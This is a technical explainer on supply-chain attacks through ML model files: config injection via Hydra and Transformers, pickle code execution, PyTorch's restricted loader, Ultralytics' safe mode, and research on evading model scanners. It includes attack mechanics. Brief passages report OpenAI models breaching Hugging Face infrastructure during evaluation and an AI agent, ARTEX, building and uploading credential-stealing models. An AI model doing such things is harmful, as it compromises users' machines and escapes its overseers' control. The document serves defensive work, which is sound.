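A configuration file that contains no code can also cause code to run if it names a function or repository that the program then loads. This is common in libraries that download models, including ones a detector team might use.

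Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, has a function called instantiate that imports a target named in the configuration and calls it with the arguments given there. In January 2026 Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, described flaws in three machine-learning libraries that passed settings from downloaded models straight to this function. The libraries were NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which was developed by researchers at Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. All three used instantiate only to create instances of their own classes, and their developers seem to have overlooked that it accepts anything callable, including Python's exec.

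Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors, a format designed to hold weights without code, but this didn't prevent the attack because it was in the settings that accompany the weights. FlexTok decoded some of its settings with literal_eval, which returned plain data as intended, but that data included the name of a function, which the next step called. Unit 42 adds that some inputs to literal_eval can use up memory or crash the program.

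The repairs differ in quality. Hydra's developers added a denylist that blocks dangerous functions by name. Unit 42 considers it trivial to evade because Python often makes the same function available under several names, and Hydra's own documentation warns against relying on it alone. NeMo 2.3.2 uses a two-stage allowlist. It checks that the target's name begins with an approved package before importing it, because importing a Python module runs the code in it. It then checks the imported object itself, since a name that begins with an approved package can still lead to a function from somewhere else. Ultralytics' test for layer classes also checks the object instead of its name.

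As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited these flaws. In October 2025, it had counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on. Almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way, so similar mistakes may well exist elsewhere.

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can load object detectors as well as language models, has a setting called trust_remote_code that is meant to prevent such attacks. By default it is False, and the library should then refuse to run Python files that come with a model. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a way around this setting, now known as CVE-2026-4372. Each model has a settings file in JSON, a text format similar to YAML. Transformers copied every field from this file into an internal settings object, including fields meant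 only for the library's own use. One of these fields selects the code for attention, an operation that relates parts of the input to one another. If the field's value had the form of a repository name, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it.

The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a settings file and discarded the public version of the field when it loaded one. However, it did not discard the internal version on loading, so an attacker could still set the field through a settings file.

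Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0, while Pluto Security lists 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the optional package kernels was installed. Pluto's range is probably more accurate, because Pluto identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between August 2025 and March 2026, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels in the same period. The kernels figure is a better guide to exposure, though it doesn't count copies inside ready-made container images.

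Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto's public disclosure to June 4. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads. Pluto blames this on the release notes, which mentioned the fix only in an inconspicuous line. A team that had locked its dependencies and was waiting for an advisory would have had little reason to update.

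A related flaw affects LightGlue, a model in Transformers that matches points between two images. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), version 5.2.0 of Transformers read a value for trust_remote_code from the model's own settings file and used it in place of the user's. The author of a malicious model could therefore grant permission on the victim's behalf. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a less serious flaw, in which versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a model's Python file to disk before asking for consent but did not run it without consent.

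Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, had the same kind of safeguard and a similar weakness. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code in one function and loaded it in another, so an attack succeeded whenever the loading function found code that the check had missed. In one case, when the user had not named a custom pipeline, the loading function turned Python's empty value, None, into the word "None" and looked for a file called `None.py`, which the check did not cover.

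Another attack depended on timing. Diffusers downloaded the settings file, checked it, and then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code after the check. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so targeting a particular victim would be impractical. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make the change and quickly undo it until it fell within the gap for some downloads.

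Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code. This is a better fix than blocking each attack separately, because any route to the code must now pass the check.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found models on Hugging Face whose settings files pointed to Python files that steal passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The code ran for anyone who loaded such a model with trust_remote_code set to True. One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning about it. JFrog found no sign of real victims, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

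Datasets carry the same risk. Zaban and Shani describe how, in July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards.

### Stricter files

A team can remove most of these risks without waiting for its suppliers. The helmet project's dataset file needs only a root folder, two image folders and twelve class names. The firm could write a small program that reads an incoming file with SafeLoader, copies those fields into a new file, and gives only the new file to the training script. With no "download" field, a missing folder causes an error and nothing runs. Copying the approved fields is safer than deleting the dangerous ones, because a later version of the library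 might add an executable field that the program doesn't know to delete.

The same program can apply a schema, a precise description of what each field may contain. Checking types isn't enough, because a web address and a Python script are both text. A useful schema for this project would require relative paths that stay inside the dataset's folder, and exactly the twelve expected class names in the expected order. The name check would also catch a swap of "helmet" and "no_helmet", which the library's own checks would accept.

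The schema for a model file should list the permitted layer names and set upper limits on layer copies and channels. Most teams use a standard architecture and never need a model file from a stranger, so they can refuse such files.

If a dataset needs a preparation script, an engineer can save it as a separate Python file, review it, and run it in a container that has no keys and can write only to the image folder. The training job then starts with the images in place and a dataset file that contains no code.

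For models from Hugging Face, Zaban and Shani recommend pinning the revision, or always requesting one particular version of the repository. Both of Diffusers' requests then fetch the same files, even if the owner changes the repository between them. Pinning doesn't protect against a version that was already malicious, so somebody still has to read its settings and any Python files before the first load.

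## Pickled weights and the code they can run

When a training script opens yolo26n.pt, it runs a small program stored in the file. Normally this program rebuilds a neural network, but such a program can do anything that Python can do on that machine. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) warns that people who download models from public sites have little or no protection against malicious pickle files, although several scanners exist.

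### What happens when PyTorch opens a .pt file

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that versions since 1.6.0 write a .pt file as an uncompressed ZIP archive. A folder called "data" holds the weights as raw numbers, in numbered files called storages. A file called data.pkl holds the pickle program. Two small entries record the format version and, since PyTorch 2.1.0, the byte order of the machine that saved the file.

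The raw numbers can't run. The pickle program gives them names and shapes and puts them in their places in the network. Python runs this program on a simple stack machine, which keeps a pile of values and follows instructions that add values to the top or take them off. Suppose a layer has 16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 16 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 weights. The instructions for rebuilding it do roughly this:

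1. Import PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors (grids of numbers) and put it on the stack.
2. Add the function's arguments, including which storage holds the 432 numbers, where in the storage they begin, and the shape of the grid.
3. Call the function with those arguments and leave the finished tensor on the stack.
4. Store the tensor in a dictionary under the layer's name.

Other instructions create an object of a named class and fill in its attributes. When the program ends, PyTorch returns the object left on the stack.

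In a malicious file, the import instruction names a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and the argument is a command instead of a shape. An unrestricted loader imports and calls this function just as it would the harmless one. Attackers can have pickle generate these instructions, because any Python class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies the function and arguments that will rebuild its objects. Many legitimate libraries use this method for objects that pickle can't copy directly.

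A tampered model can still load because the attacker only has to add instructions to the pickle. These can run first and discard their result, which leaves the stack as it was. The original instructions then rebuild the network. The tensor storages are unchanged, so the detector draws the same boxes and a test on validation images doesn't reveal the tampering.

Checking the loaded object doesn't help, because the attacker's code has already run by the time the training script receives the object. The checksums that PyTorch normally stores for each entry in the archive don't help either. They reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits data.pkl can calculate a new checksum for it.

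### Findings 2 and 4 in YOLOv7

Under finding 2, Crighton and colleagues list seven YOLOv7 files that load or save pickles, including the detection and training scripts, the code that reads datasets, and a script for resuming interrupted runs on Amazon's cloud.

They consider one function in hubconf.py particularly risky. Given a model name such as "yolov7", it builds the network from a YAML file in the repository, then loads a weights file of the same name, downloading one if none is on the disk. An attacker who took over the site that hosts the weights could run code on every machine that downloaded them afterwards. The function needs only the numbers from the download, because the YAML file already defines the network's structure. Loading those numbers can run an attacker's code only because YOLOv7 stores them in a pickle file.

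Finding 4 concerns the network description inside a checkpoint, which YOLOv7 evaluates as it does a model YAML. The model object holds this description in its "yaml" attribute, a Python dictionary with the same rows as the YAML file. In the reviewers' scenario, the attacker writes a model class with a malicious string in that attribute, and the victim creates an object from the class, saves it as a .pt file and trains from it. An attacker could more simply save the .pt file themselves and publish it.

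Finding 4 becomes important once somebody has fixed finding 2. Until then, a pickled checkpoint can run code anyway. The malicious string is ordinary text in a dictionary, so a loader that accepts only approved classes would still restore it with the rest of the model, and the training script would then evaluate it. It is therefore necessary both to use a safer loader and to remove `eval`.

For finding 2, the reviewers recommend PyTorch's restricted loader in the short term, possibly with a scanner, and a code-free format such as safetensors in the long term. For finding 4, their short-term advice is to support only pretrained weights from the project's GitHub repository and to verify each download with a checksum. The checksum would catch a copy altered elsewhere, but it wouldn't help if the attacker could change both the file and the published checksum. Supporting only the project's weights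 also rules out those trained by other teams.

### An allowlist for pickle

PyTorch's restricted loader, selected by setting `weights_only=True`, reads the same files but runs their instructions on its own version of the stack machine. When an instruction refers to a function or class, the loader looks up the full name in an allowlist. If the name is there, the loader uses the matching object; otherwise, it stops with an error. It never imports anything in response to a file's instructions. The default list covers what is needed to rebuild plain tensors and some basic Python types.

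This loader was optional for years. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change, and since version 2.6 its loading function has used the restricted loader unless the caller chooses otherwise. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki justified the change by citing a case in which an intern at ByteDance attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code in model checkpoints. The victims were loading files from inside their own organization, which people are less likely to suspect.

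Developers can add trusted names to the allowlist. PyTorch also has a function that lists the names in a checkpoint that aren't on the allowlist, without running the file. It can miss types that the pickle program builds as it runs, such as some of NumPy's number types, so an empty result doesn't guarantee that the file will load.

Two environment variables affect the choice of loader. One forces every load in the process to use the restricted loader, which is useful when an operator can't edit the loading code. The other restores the old unrestricted default wherever the code doesn't specify a loader. An attacker who can set environment variables, as in one of the YOLOv7 threat scenarios, could use the second to undo the protection without changing any program or model file.

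### Flaws in the restricted loader

The allowlist protects users only if the loader enforces it correctly, and researchers have found two serious flaws. GitHub's advisory *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (April 18, 2025) reports that a malicious model could run code even with `weights_only` set to True. The researcher who found the flaw noted that PyTorch's own documentation treated this setting as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. A team that followed the YOLOv7 reviewers' advice in October 2023 and switched to the restricted loader was still exposed until it upgraded.

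The later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public on January 27, 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* describes two missing checks. The instruction that stores an item in a dictionary also worked on objects that weren't dictionaries, and the loader didn't check that a storage contained as many numbers as the file declared. A malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. All versions before 2.10.0 are affected.

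| PyTorch version | Default loader | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 and earlier | Unrestricted | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | Restricted | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 2.10.0 and later | Restricted | Fixed | Fixed |

Both flaws matter less than an unrestricted load, which can run code from the checkpoint without exploiting any flaw. With the restricted loader, a checkpoint is more like an image, in that the remaining code-execution risk comes from parser bugs that updates can fix.

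There is little evidence that attackers have used the memory flaw. GCVE (2026) reproduces an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation as of January 30, only three days after publication. The assessment is therefore weak evidence about the months since.

Old versions of PyTorch stay in use for a long time. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two PyTorch packages as vulnerable, version 1.13.1 in Debian's "bookworm" release and version 2.6.0 in "trixie". In the PyTorch developer forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't upgrade tried to copy ten code changes into version 2.1.2 and got a series of errors. Someone replied that the version was too old for this to be worthwhile, and that the earlier flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do anyway.

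That advice is sound for a team that trains all its own models, but it's less useful for object detection, where almost every project starts from weights somebody else trained. The helmet project can reasonably trust Ultralytics' official file, but not a helmet detector a stranger uploaded to a model-sharing site, however well it performs.

### Why YOLO checkpoints fail the safe default

PyTorch recommends saving only a state dict, a dictionary that links each layer's name to its numbers. To use one, a program builds the network from its own code and then fills in the numbers.

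YOLO checkpoints usually contain the whole model object, not just its weights. This is convenient because one file holds the structure, class names and weights, and the loader doesn't need to know in advance which model it will get. But the file's pickle program refers to the Python classes of the model and its layers, and PyTorch's default allowlist doesn't include Ultralytics' classes. When PyTorch 2.6 began applying the allowlist by default, checkpoints that had worked for years stopped loading.

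One demo on Hugging Face broke this way. Its copy of Ultralytics' library called PyTorch's loading function without specifying a loader. With the new default, PyTorch rejected the checkpoint and the demo couldn't start.

The error message suggests either setting `weights_only` to False, with a warning to do so only for a trusted file, or adding the rejected name to the allowlist. PyTorch's documentation and the announcement of the new default both recommend setting it to False for old checkpoints that contain whole models. This is one small change and nearly always works, while the allowlist can take several attempts because each error reports only one name.

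The allowlist can also fail for reasons that are hard to see. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, stoneMason101 describes adding a NumPy function to the list and then getting an error that the same function wasn't allowed. The reply suggests a difference between NumPy versions. NumPy has renamed its internal "core" module to "_core", so the function's full name in the file may differ from the one in the installed library. PyTorch lets a program register a function under the name in the file, but a beginner is unlikely to know this.

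Downgrading to PyTorch 2.5 also gets rid of the error, and it brings back the flaw that version 2.6 fixed.

These workarounds are risky because a malicious file produces almost the same error message as a legitimate YOLO checkpoint. The only informative difference is the rejected name near the end. An engineer should expect to see a class from Ultralytics' model code there, but a set of weights should not contain a function that starts programs. Someone used to switching the restriction off when the message appears may never read that far. Listing all the unapproved names before loading is better than reading them one error at a time, because a malicious file can also contain the expected names.

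### Ultralytics' safe loading mode

Ultralytics version 8.4.67, released in June 2026, added a safe loading mode that users can turn on by setting the environment variable ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD to true. It was off by default at release so that existing projects would keep working, and it is still off by default in the current library. Unless the user opts in, the library requests an unrestricted load, so PyTorch's safer default doesn't protect people who open YOLO weights in the usual way.

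With the mode on, Ultralytics' function torch_safe_load first lists the names in the checkpoint without running it. It adds a name from the library's model code or from PyTorch's layers to the allowlist only if the name belongs to a known module and refers to a class of the right kind. For layers, that means a class derived from PyTorch's Module. A few other classes and functions are approved individually. PyTorch's restricted loader then opens the file with this extended list. If the file contains a name that isn't on the list, the user gets an error that recommends an official Ultralytics model and, unlike PyTorch's own message, doesn't suggest turning the protection off.

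A serious weakness of the mode is that on PyTorch versions older than 2.6, the function turns the restriction off and loads the file normally, without a warning. A team that sets the variable on all its machines could have one old server where it has no effect. Stopping with an error would be safer, and an operator can have the training script check PyTorch's version at startup and stop if it is too old. Requiring at least 2.10.0 also rules out both known flaws in the restricted loader.

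Pickle was not designed to be restricted, and the safe mode needed more work in later releases. At first it rejected some of Ultralytics' own checkpoints, including YOLOv8 and YOLO11 models for tasks other than detection, because they use Python's getattr function. This function fetches any attribute of an object by name, so a file with unrestricted access to it could get from a harmless object to dangerous ones. Since version 8.4.69, when a file names getattr, the loader substitutes a function that returns only certain attributes of layers and enumerations (fixed sets of named options) and raises an error for everything else.

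According to Ultralytics' *New Release* announcement for version 8.4.95, raw checkpoints from a user's own training runs had contained objects used only to calculate the training error, as well as NumPy values that a restricted loader might reject. The library now leaves both out. This matters because a firm should load its own checkpoints in safe mode too, since anyone who can write to the folder where an interrupted run keeps its state can replace the file that the next run will open.

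Ultralytics' *New Release* announcement for version 8.4.126 describes a bug that affected programs loading several checkpoints at once. PyTorch keeps a single allowlist for the whole process, and each load removed its temporary additions when it finished, even if another load still needed them. Ultralytics now leaves approved names on the list until the process ends. As a side effect, every later restricted load in the same process accepts them too, including loads by other libraries. Ultralytics considers all of these names safe, so the added risk is small, but an operator can no longer assume that a restricted load elsewhere in the program uses only PyTorch's default list.

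Safe mode limits which code a checkpoint can call, but it doesn't check whether the weights are good, so a checkpoint that passes can still contain a backdoor.

### A missing module and an unsafe "safe" mode

An older copy of Ultralytics' loader on Hugging Face contains two features that the current version has dropped.

If a checkpoint referred to a Python module that wasn't on the machine, the Ultralytics loader used to log a warning, install a package of that name and load the file again. This was meant to help people whose models used an extra library, but it also let the author of a checkpoint choose which software the machine installed. An attacker could publish a malicious package under an unused name and refer to it in a checkpoint. The harmful code would be in the package, and the checkpoint itself would contain only an unfamiliar import. Ultralytics stated in the log message that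 it planned to remove the feature, and the current loader raises an error instead of installing anything.

The other was an earlier safe mode, which approved whole modules, whereas the present one approves individual names. One approved module was "builtins", which holds Python's basic functions, including eval and exec. A malicious file could therefore run any code using only functions from approved modules.

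Safe mode was also too strict to return a working YOLO model. It replaced every class outside the approved modules, including the detector's own model class, with an empty placeholder, so it could only show what a checkpoint contained. If a load failed because of a missing module, the second attempt was unrestricted even when the user had requested safe mode.

### The label cache as a narrow allowlist

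The allowlist for the label cache can be small because developers know exactly what the file should contain. Plain numbers and text don't require imports, so Ultralytics' loader approves only eight exact names. Four are for NumPy arrays, including one function that appears twice because its module was renamed. The other four are for file paths, because the names needed differ between Windows and other systems and between Python versions.

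The loader checks both the module and the name, so approving NumPy's array class doesn't approve anything else in NumPy. A request for an unapproved name stops the load with an error.

The same approach is harder to apply to checkpoints. A YOLO model may contain dozens of layer types, and each new model adds more. Ultralytics found that approving everything in advance took about 660 entries and nearly doubled the loading time of a checkpoint that used only 20 of them. The loader therefore now registers only the names it finds in the file. The list of names it could approve is still far longer than the cache's and more likely to include something an attacker can misuse.

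Some files don't need an allowlist. Depth maps, which record the distance to each pixel, can come in NumPy's own format, and the library reads these with pickle support switched off. Arrays of plain numbers load normally, but a file containing pickled objects causes an error.

A team that receives a dataset from outside can avoid the cache problem more simply by deleting any .cache files. The library will rebuild them from the labels, which makes the next start slower. Deleting them also removes forged labels that exist only in the cache and protects users of older versions. In YOLOv7, the code that reads datasets is among the files listed under finding 2.

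### The same mistake in other image software

A detector project may load checkpoints through libraries other than its main one. For example, developers often use networks from Hugging Face's timm (PyTorch Image Models) library as the first stage of a detector. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that timm did not properly validate checkpoints, so a malicious one could run code with the permissions of the program that opened it. The victim has to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. Version 1.0.26 contains the fix.

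Zero Day Initiative, which collects vulnerability reports, notified the developers on February 5, 2026 and published its advisory on July 30, almost six months later. Setting ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD would not have protected a team in the meantime, because it affects only Ultralytics' own loading function.

A case in ComfyUI is worse because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to open a file. ComfyUI is a program for generating and editing images, in which users connect processing steps, called nodes, into a workflow. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68771* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in version 0.23.0. The server's image upload function also accepted pickle files and required no login. An attacker could upload a pickle file and then submit a workflow with a node that loads training data. The node would open the file with PyTorch's loading function,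 and the hidden code would run on the server.

The entry lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 9.3 on a newer one. An attacker could use ComfyUI's upload function to get a file to the victim, which was the hard part of attacking YOLOv7 with pickled weights.

This flaw is dangerous because strangers can write to the place the node reads from. Each half might have passed a review on its own, since an upload function that stores a file without opening it does little immediate harm, and a node that reads training data from the server's own disk appears to be using local, trusted files. The helmet project could make the same mistake if it let site managers upload photographs to a shared folder and later trained from it. A file with the right name could then reach a pickle loader as a label cache or a checkpoint. The upload service should check that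 each file is an image and choose the stored name and extension itself, and the training job should take its checkpoints from a folder the upload service can't write to.

### Loading weights from outside

For Ultralytics' official models, the helmet project needs only PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, a recent version of the library and the ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD setting. The engineers should test the setting with their own models first, since a checkpoint with custom layers won't load.

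If safe mode rejects a checkpoint that the team wants, an engineer can check the list of unapproved names. One or two layer classes from a known project may be acceptable after somebody has read their code. The name alone isn't enough, because approving a class means trusting whatever it does when the loader creates an object from it and fills in the object's attributes from the file.

Another option is to convert the file once on a disposable machine with no keys and no network access. The engineer can load the checkpoint there without restrictions, extract the state dict and save it to a new file. The training machine then builds the network from a model description the team already trusts and opens the new file with PyTorch's restricted loader.

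Restricting the final load is essential because, if the original checkpoint was malicious, its code ran during the conversion and may have written something other than plain tensors to the new file. The restricted loader would reject any function it didn't recognize, and the disposable machine would have had no passwords for the code to steal.

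## Scanning weight files on model hubs

A checkpoint that passes a model scanner may still be unsafe to open without restrictions. Scanners report anything in a weights file that looks dangerous. Hugging Face runs several on uploaded models, and an engineer can run others after downloading a file. Scanners catch crude attacks, but researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that got past all or nearly all the scanners they tried.

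Pickle is still common enough for this to matter. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3 per cent). *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found pickle files in about 44.9 per cent of popular repositories in March 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because *PICKLEBALL* included old repositories that people still download, but they suggest that newer models use pickle less.

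### Reading the instructions or watching them run

A static scanner reads the instructions of the pickle program inside a weight file without executing them. It checks the name of each function or class the program would import against a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist, while Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both, and Hugging Face leaves users to judge any name on neither list.

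A function's name alone is weak evidence that a weight file is malicious. Some legitimate YOLO checkpoints use Python's getattr function, but attackers use it too, so a scanner that checks only names has to either accept both the legitimate and malicious files or flag both.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, also tracks the values on pickle's stack. It therefore identifies which function the program would call and with what arguments, and an automated analysis then checks whether the call is consistent with rebuilding a model. In tests on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the benign ones. These results are very good, but DITTO's developers assembled the test set themselves, and attackers have had little time to design files to evade it.

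Dynamic scanners load the model and monitor what happens. ModelTracer records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to start another program or open a network connection. It records these calls whichever Python function made them, so attackers can't hide them by using an unfamiliar function. However, the scan runs any malicious code in the model, so it needs an isolated machine. ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues gave it, because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Malicious code can also stay inactive when it detects a test environment, and *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) used this as one of its variations against ModelTracer.

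### Why a denylist is never complete

Any function that passes its argument to one that runs commands is also dangerous. Python's libraries contain many such wrappers, most with harmless-looking names. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for them in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and pandas, three packages that machine-learning users often have installed. Their program traced which functions pass an argument to something dangerous, and a language model then wrote a test attack for each candidate. Of the 108 attacks that passed an automatic check, 104 worked. After some manual work, the team had 133 usable functions. The best of four scanners, Protect AI's online service, missed 89 per cent of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

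Scanner developers can add these names to their denylists but have been slow to do so. Pradhan and colleagues later ran newer releases of two of the scanners on 57 malicious files from this research. PickleScan detected seven and ModelScan detected none. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 57 because these functions are not on its allowlist.

A scanner also has to find the pickle program, and it does so with different code from the library that will load the model. Liu and colleagues counted 22 routes by which five machine-learning frameworks load a pickle from a model file, many of them through layers of archiving or compression. On 19 of these routes, all four scanners missed even an obviously malicious pickle. They also found nine faults that let a malformed file crash a scanner without stopping the real loader, and seven of them worked against all four scanners. Teams that scan downloads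 automatically should therefore treat a crash or an unsupported format as a failed check.

Pradhan and colleagues' three attacks depend on software outside the weights file. In two of them, the pickle calls a function from an obscure package or from a Python file supplied with the model. In the third, the victim installs a package that replaces one of Python's standard modules, so a name on the allowlist refers to the attacker's code. The researchers put each attack into 1,000 popular text-generation models and ran five open-source tools on the results. They also uploaded a few samples to four hubs. On Hugging Face, PickleScan marked two of the three attacks as suspicious, but none of the site's five scanners flagged the replaced module. OpenCSG's scanner did not examine the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models.

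Of the three attacks, only the replaced module gets past PyTorch's restricted loader, but it requires the victim to have already installed the attacker's package. That package could do harm without any model, so the weights file mainly helps to hide the attack. When Pradhan and colleagues made the loader check that standard modules come from Python's own folders, it caught every attack with no additional false alarms.

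The other two attacks work only when the restricted loader is off, which it is in Ultralytics' library unless the user sets ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD. They also require the extra package or file to be on the machine.

### The cost of false alarms

Kellas and colleagues and Pradhan and colleagues both compare scanners to PyTorch's restricted loader. A loader raises a false alarm when it refuses to open a benign model.

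| Tool | Kellas: missed, of 84 malicious | Kellas: false alarms, of 252 benign | Pradhan: missed, of 3,000 malicious | Pradhan: false alarms, of 3,000 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
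| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fickling caught every attack in Pradhan and colleagues' test, but it also flagged 94 per cent of the benign models, so its warnings barely helped to tell malicious models from benign ones. The restricted loader rejected a far smaller share of benign models in that test than in Kellas and colleagues' test, because Pradhan and colleagues used text-generation models, while the Kellas sample included 63 YOLO models, all of which the loader rejected. The Kellas result is therefore the relevant one for a team working on object detectors.

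Even a moderate rate of false alarms is a problem when malicious files are rare. In Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, about a quarter. If ten of every 10,000 checkpoints are malicious, a scanner that catches all ten but flags a quarter of the rest produces about 2,500 false alarms. A scanner with DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce about 70, which a security team might be able to investigate.

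Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. Of the 8,859 pickle files for which Qin and colleagues found a scan result, 2,998 were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign in their tests. Liu and colleagues warn that users who see many warnings about harmless files will stop reading them, and that even a careful reader may not recognize a dangerous function by its name.

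After Liu and colleagues reported their findings to vendors, Protect AI improved its online scanner and paid them $6,000. More than 40 further reports were still awaiting review. The developers of Keras, a machine-learning library, closed one route in version 3.9.0. The team behind TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered another an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in NeMo but postponed fixing the other for a year, saying it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". Pradhan and colleagues planned to notify Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, and report no replies.

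### An allowlist derived from the library

PickleBall tries to tailor an allowlist to each library. It starts from the source code of the class that the library's loading function should return, such as a detection model. It adds the classes of that object's attributes, then the classes of their attributes, and so on until it finds no more. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall adds that function too. The resulting policy has a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For YOLO11, the lists had 1,816 and 61 entries respectively.

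When a checkpoint refers to a name outside the policy, PickleBall's loader inserts a stub, an empty placeholder, and continues. It raises an error only if something later tries to use the stub. A checkpoint can therefore load even if it contains leftover training records that the policy doesn't cover, as long as nothing uses them.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on models from 16 libraries. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader. Generating a policy took less than 30 seconds per library, and enforcing it added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to each load. The method isn't fully automatic yet, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries before the analysis would work. An attacker might also be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no such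 attack.

Detectors had the worst results. PickleBall loaded four of 12 YOLOv5 models and 15 of 51 YOLO11 models. Many of the rejected checkpoints refer to a class by a different path from the one in the library's code, so the names don't match. On test images from COCO, the detectors that loaded gave the same results as with an ordinary loader.

Kellas and colleagues suggest that library developers could generate a policy for each release and publish it with the code. Ultralytics' safe loading mode is similar, and it is more practical for the helmet project because Ultralytics maintains it.

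### What attackers have uploaded

Attackers have put malicious pickles on Hugging Face several times. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes an early group, which the security company ReversingLabs named "nullifAI". These models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports another case from March 2026. The file was presented as a language model but was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold one. It stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished.

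A warning doesn't necessarily stop anyone from downloading the file. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described pickled weights that collected environment variables and contacted outside servers when PyTorch loaded them. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still public.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that had over 200,000 downloads, the most of any repository in these reports, before Hugging Face removed it. The harmful code was in a Python script called loader.py, so a user who scanned only the weights would have missed it. The script fetched a program that steals information from Windows computers.

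In November 2026, JFrog found models that stole credentials. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded them under the direction of somebody JFrog could not identify. The first model had the same malicious code in its Python files and in two pickle files. PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickles, but not the Python files. Another model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. While testing the first model, the agent published its own API key and database password. Because the code sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

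Two days after Hugging Face disabled those models, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious and came from two accounts. All five contained language models in GGUF, a format for running such models on one's own computer. The attacks used the chat template, a small script in the file that formats each conversation as input for the model.

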